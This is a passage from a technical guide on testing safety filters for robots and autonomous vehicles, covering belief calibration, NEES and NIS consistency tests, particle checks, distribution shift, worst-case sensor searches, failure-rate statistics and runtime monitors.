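While the shield fades, the policy sometimes takes an action that the shield would have blocked, and it can learn from the result to avoid that action itself. The researchers suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. If a violation could injure someone, the shield should stay on, because only a permanent shield prevented all violations.

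## Testing the belief and the filter

A permanent shield is only as reliable as the belief it checks, so a tester should examine the belief before the filter. Suppose the sensor at the crossing is right 70% of the time, but the observation model still uses 85%. After three "clear" readings from the 50:50 start, the belief puts the probability of a blockage at 1.5%. With the correct accuracy, the probability is 28% after the first reading, 15% after the second and 8.4% after the third. A filter with a 2% limit therefore works as designed but lets the robot go when the probability of a blockage is about four times that limit.

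### Comparing the belief with the true state

In a simulator, the tester knows the true state at every step. The first check is to group the steps at which the belief gave a similar probability of danger, say 1% to 2%, and count how often the danger was real. If the observed frequency matches the predicted probability in every group, the belief is *calibrated*. In 200 runs that begin with three "clear" readings, a calibrated belief of 1.5% would mean about three blockages. With the 70% sensor, there would be about 17.

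This test works only if the simulated sensor makes errors at the real rate. If the simulator and the belief both use a sensor accuracy of 85%, they will agree even if that figure is wrong, and the test can find only programming mistakes and approximation errors. To find a wrong sensor model, the tester needs readings from the real sensor taken when the true state is known. In 100 such readings, a sensor with 70% accuracy would be right about 70 times instead of the expected 85, a gap of more than four standard deviations.

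For a continuous state, the tester can check the belief's *coverage*. A region to which the belief gives 90% probability should contain the true state 90% of the time. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) makes this check for intervals of many sizes. A safety filter needs the check on the widest intervals, because a belief can have the right coverage at 90% but not at 99%.

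This test can give misleading results when the belief is not Gaussian. *Learning to Bias* (2026) checks particle filters with a region computed from the particles' mean and covariance, as if the belief were Gaussian. If a vehicle is equally likely to be near +4 or −4 metres, the 90% region runs from about −6.6 to +6.6 metres. It always contains the vehicle, so measured coverage is above the required 90%, even though the region is centred on a place where the vehicle cannot be.

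For a Gaussian belief, the usual test is the *normalised estimation error squared* (NEES), eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the error in the mean and P is the covariance. Its average should equal the number of state variables. A higher average means that the belief is too confident or its mean is biased, but Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* that NEES can't distinguish between these problems. A covariance that is too large can also offset the effect of a bias. In one dimension, a belief with twice the correct variance and a constant bias of one true standard deviation has an average NEES of exactly 1, the same as a perfect belief.

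Yan and colleagues therefore test for bias first. They divide each error by its stated uncertainty and flip the signs at random at least 1,000 times. Without bias, positive and negative errors are equally common, so flipping makes no systematic difference. If the original errors are more lopsided than almost all the flipped sets, the estimator is biased. The tester can then subtract the average error and check the spread separately. In simulations, the full procedure correctly identified the fault in 80% to 100% of cases.

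Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. A partly learned filter in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) was more accurate than an ordinary Kalman filter, but its average NEES was 15.55 against an expected 6. Most of the excess came from velocity, which had a NEES of 12.2 against an expected 3, while position had 3.3. A safety filter that uses this belief to calculate braking distance would rely on the velocity estimate, which is the worst calibrated part.

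### Comparing predicted and actual readings

A deployed machine rarely knows the true state, but it can compare each reading with its prediction. In the Kalman filter's notation, the gap, or *innovation*, is ν = z − Hx̄, and its predicted covariance is S = HP̄Hᵀ + R. The *normalised innovation squared* (NIS) is

NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν

If the model is right, NIS follows a chi-square distribution whose mean is the number of quantities in each reading.

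On the straight track, the predicted position was 7.5 metres with variance 1, and the sensor's error variance was 0.25, so S is 1.25. A reading of 9.4 metres gives 1.9²/1.25 = 2.9. This is below 3.84, which the result exceeds 5% of the time when the model is correct, so the reading does not suggest a fault. The faulty reading of 75 metres gives about 3,600.

Smaller faults show up only over many readings. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages NIS over a window, so that the test can run without the true state. For 20 readings of one quantity, the average should lie between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of windows. If the track sensor's error variance is really 1, the average NIS settles at about 2.7, well outside this range. The belief's position variance after each reading is still 0.155, when it should be 0.49.

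The crossing has only two possible readings, but the same idea applies. If the robot keeps looking, the reading should change from one look to the next about 29% of the time with an 85% sensor and about 43% of the time with a 70% sensor. The difference would be clear from a log of a few hundred looks.

A constant bias can pass the innovation test. If the track sensor always reads 1 metre short, the estimate soon settles 1 metre short, so later readings match the predictions and NIS averages 1. NEES averages 7.5, but calculating it requires the true position. This error is dangerous with a wall ahead, because the vehicle is closer to it than the belief indicates.

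*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) found a similar fault in a simulated system that tracks a drone from the mobile-network signals it reflects. NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, which suggested that the tracker overestimated its uncertainty, but NEES averaged 23.29 against an expected 4, which showed that it greatly underestimated it. The distance readings were consistently about 8 metres off, and the tracker's estimated uncertainty fell as these readings accumulated. Changing the assumed sensor noise couldn't correct both figures, because it moves them in the same direction.

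The two tests can also rank estimators differently. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) applied both to the position estimates of four filters on real driving data, and the ranking by NIS was the reverse of the ranking by NEES. The filter with the most consistent NIS had 79% of its NIS values in the 90% range, but only 33% of its NEES values.

Estimators often discard surprising readings before they reach the test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates how much this lowers the average NIS. If the track estimator rejects every reading with a NIS above 3.84, the average for the rest is 0.76 even when the model is right. With the noisier sensor it would be about 1.05, ignoring the effect of rejections on later predictions. A tester expecting 1 would miss the fault unless they also checked the rejection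 rate, which would be about 23% instead of 5%.

Innovations should also be uncorrelated over time. Checking for correlation can reveal a run of small errors in the same direction, which a test of error size can miss. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) found correlations mainly in its vaccination data, although NEES was consistent for hospital cases and deaths.

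### Checking the particles

A particle filter also needs a check of its effective sample size. A low value indicates weight degeneracy, but a high one doesn't mean the particles fit the reading. If all 100 particles at the crossing are "clear" and the sensor reads "blocked", every weight is multiplied by 0.15, so the weights stay equal and the effective sample size stays at 100.

The tester should therefore also record the average likelihood before normalisation, which is the probability of the reading according to the particles. The tester can also replay the same readings with ten times as many particles. If the estimated danger changes enough to alter the filter's decisions, the original number of particles was too small. This test finds approximation errors but not a wrong model, because adding particles only brings the estimate closer to the model's answer.

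### New policies and new environments

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift after testing. In a *control-based shift*, a new policy changes which states the system visits. In a *deployment shift*, the sensor's error rates in those states change, for example because of rain.

| Basis of the guarantee | New policy | New error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact belief under a correct model | holds | fails |
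| Intervals for each state's error rates | holds | holds only if the new rates are inside the intervals |
| Conformal sets and thresholds | may fail, because the mix of cases has changed | may fail |
| Belief support | holds | holds unless a reading occurs in a state where the model rules it out |

For example, a guarantee based on the earlier interval of 79% to 90% for the crossing sensor's accuracy would fail for the sensor that is only 70% accurate, because 70% is outside that interval.

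The first column also assumes that the state includes everything that affects the sensor. Suppose the crossing sensor is right 90% of the time from nearby and 70% from far away. If three-quarters of the test readings came from nearby, its measured accuracy would be 85%. A new policy that always looks from far away would lower the accuracy to 70%, even though neither the sensor nor the weather had changed.

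*Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) reports a modelling error of this kind. Its tracker used a direction formula valid only for targets nearly straight ahead of the antenna. Tests with one such target didn't reveal the error, but tests with three targets at different heights did. Testers should therefore rerun the belief checks whenever the policy, the filter or its risk limit changes, since any of these changes can send the machine to different states.

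### Testing the whole loop

Once the belief passes its tests, the tester runs the estimator, policy and filter together. The tester should report stuck runs and safe completions alongside failures, because a filter can lower its failure rate just by stopping runs early.

The tester then repeats the runs over a range of risk limits. This shows how many safe completions are lost with each reduction in failures, and whether any limit is usable. The final figures should come from fresh runs at the chosen limit, not the runs used to choose it.

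Next comes a search for the worst sensor behaviour that the model allows. Scarbro and Mangal use the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw ten candidate sensors whose error rates are inside the measured intervals.
2. Run the system five times with each one.
3. Keep the candidates that cause the most failures, and draw the next ten from a distribution fitted to them.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then test the result in new runs.

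The search for the worst-case sensor was too weak to find it. With a threshold of 0.85 on the aircraft-taxiing task, the envelope shield failed in 35% of runs with the sensor the search selected as worst and in 43.5% with randomly chosen sensors. Five runs per candidate can measure a failure rate only in steps of 20 percentage points, so candidates can easily survive the search by chance. The search was also run against the envelope shield, and its result was reused for the other shields, which may have different weaknesses. A tester should use more runs per candidate, search separately for each filter, and check that the selected sensor is at least as harmful as a random one.

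Such a search can find failures that random testing misses. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added errors to a commercial truck planner's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 simulated runs. After 1,000 training runs each, one search method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 new runs and another in 3.1%.

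These percentages measure how well the searches work, not how often the truck would crash. The first method mostly repeated one pattern of errors, while the second found more varied and much more probable ones. In four of the second method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. The other five were planner failures. An engineer fixing the system would probably learn more from those five than from hundreds of versions of one improbable failure.

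Every run should also log the reading, the belief, the proposed and executed actions, the calculated risk and the reason for any override. The tester can then find repeated refusals and count how often the filter blocked a safe action. Replaying the log through a second estimator that uses only executed actions will show whether the running system updated its belief with proposed actions that were never executed.

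### What no failures can prove

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence. For 200 runs, that rate is 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, approximates it as 3/n for more than 30 cases. By this rule, the 2,000 random truck runs can't rule out a collision rate as high as 0.15%.

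| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 23,024 |

The last row is the limit per interval needed to meet a 1% limit over a 50-interval mission. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs 473 runs with at most one failure, and has to decide to allow that failure before the test starts.

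The calculation assumes that the runs represent the conditions of use. Two hundred steps of one run don't count as 200 runs, because a single wrong belief can affect every step. Runs in which the system gets stuck also provide little evidence. If the engineers change the filter after a failure, the count starts again.

### Warning signs while the system runs

Some faults appear only after deployment, so the checks on readings should keep running. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent windows.

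*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a monitor that bets against the model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, it assigns a payoff to every possible outcome, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for what happened. The payoffs must average at most 1 under every set of probabilities the model allows. If the model is right, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the run, so an alarm set at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

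In one example, the model gives a robot's moves to the right a success rate between 65% and 85%, but wind has raised the actual rate to 95%. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each slip. Even at 85%, the highest rate the model allows, the average multiplier is 0.995, so wealth doesn't grow on average if the model is correct. At 95%, wealth reaches 20 after about 67 moves.

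The monitor can detect only differences that its bets depend on. The same wind lowers the success rate of moves to the left to 55%. If the robot moves left and right equally often, the overall success rate is still 75%, as the model predicts, so a monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities can't detect the wind, but one that also uses the robot's position can, because the robot drifts to the right.

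*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) builds a monitor that estimates the risk of an imminent safety violation from uncertain observations. A machine also needs a separate alarm for errors in the model, because a risk estimate from a wrong model can stay low even just before a collision.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average NIS is too high, or the estimator rejects many readings | a noisier sensor or a wrong motion model | slow down, assume more noise and compare with another sensor |
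| Average NIS is too low | too much assumed noise, or discarded readings | correct for the discarded readings before reducing the assumed noise |
| Effective sample size or average likelihood collapses | few particles fit the reading | add particles that fit recent readings, and hold risky actions until the estimate settles |
| The betting monitor raises an alarm | the model no longer fits the system | stop relying on the filter's guarantee, switch to the fallback and collect new labelled readings |
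| The filter keeps overriding the policy without progress | deadlock | take a safe action that gathers information, then call for help after a fixed time |
| No action passes the filter | the belief is too uncertain, or the limit is too strict | make a safe stop instead of relaxing the limit automatically |

*Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes adding particles in this way as a remedy for particle depletion. The added particles can restore a state the filter has lost, but they can't correct a wrong sensor model.

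More readings can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one if both produce the same readings. Wan and colleagues give two ways to keep operating in this case: allow only actions that are safe in both states, or prove from the system's design that it can't reach the dangerous one. The fallback too must be safe even if the belief is wrong. Waiting at the crossing is safe whether the way is clear or blocked, but stopping in a fast lane may cause a collision.
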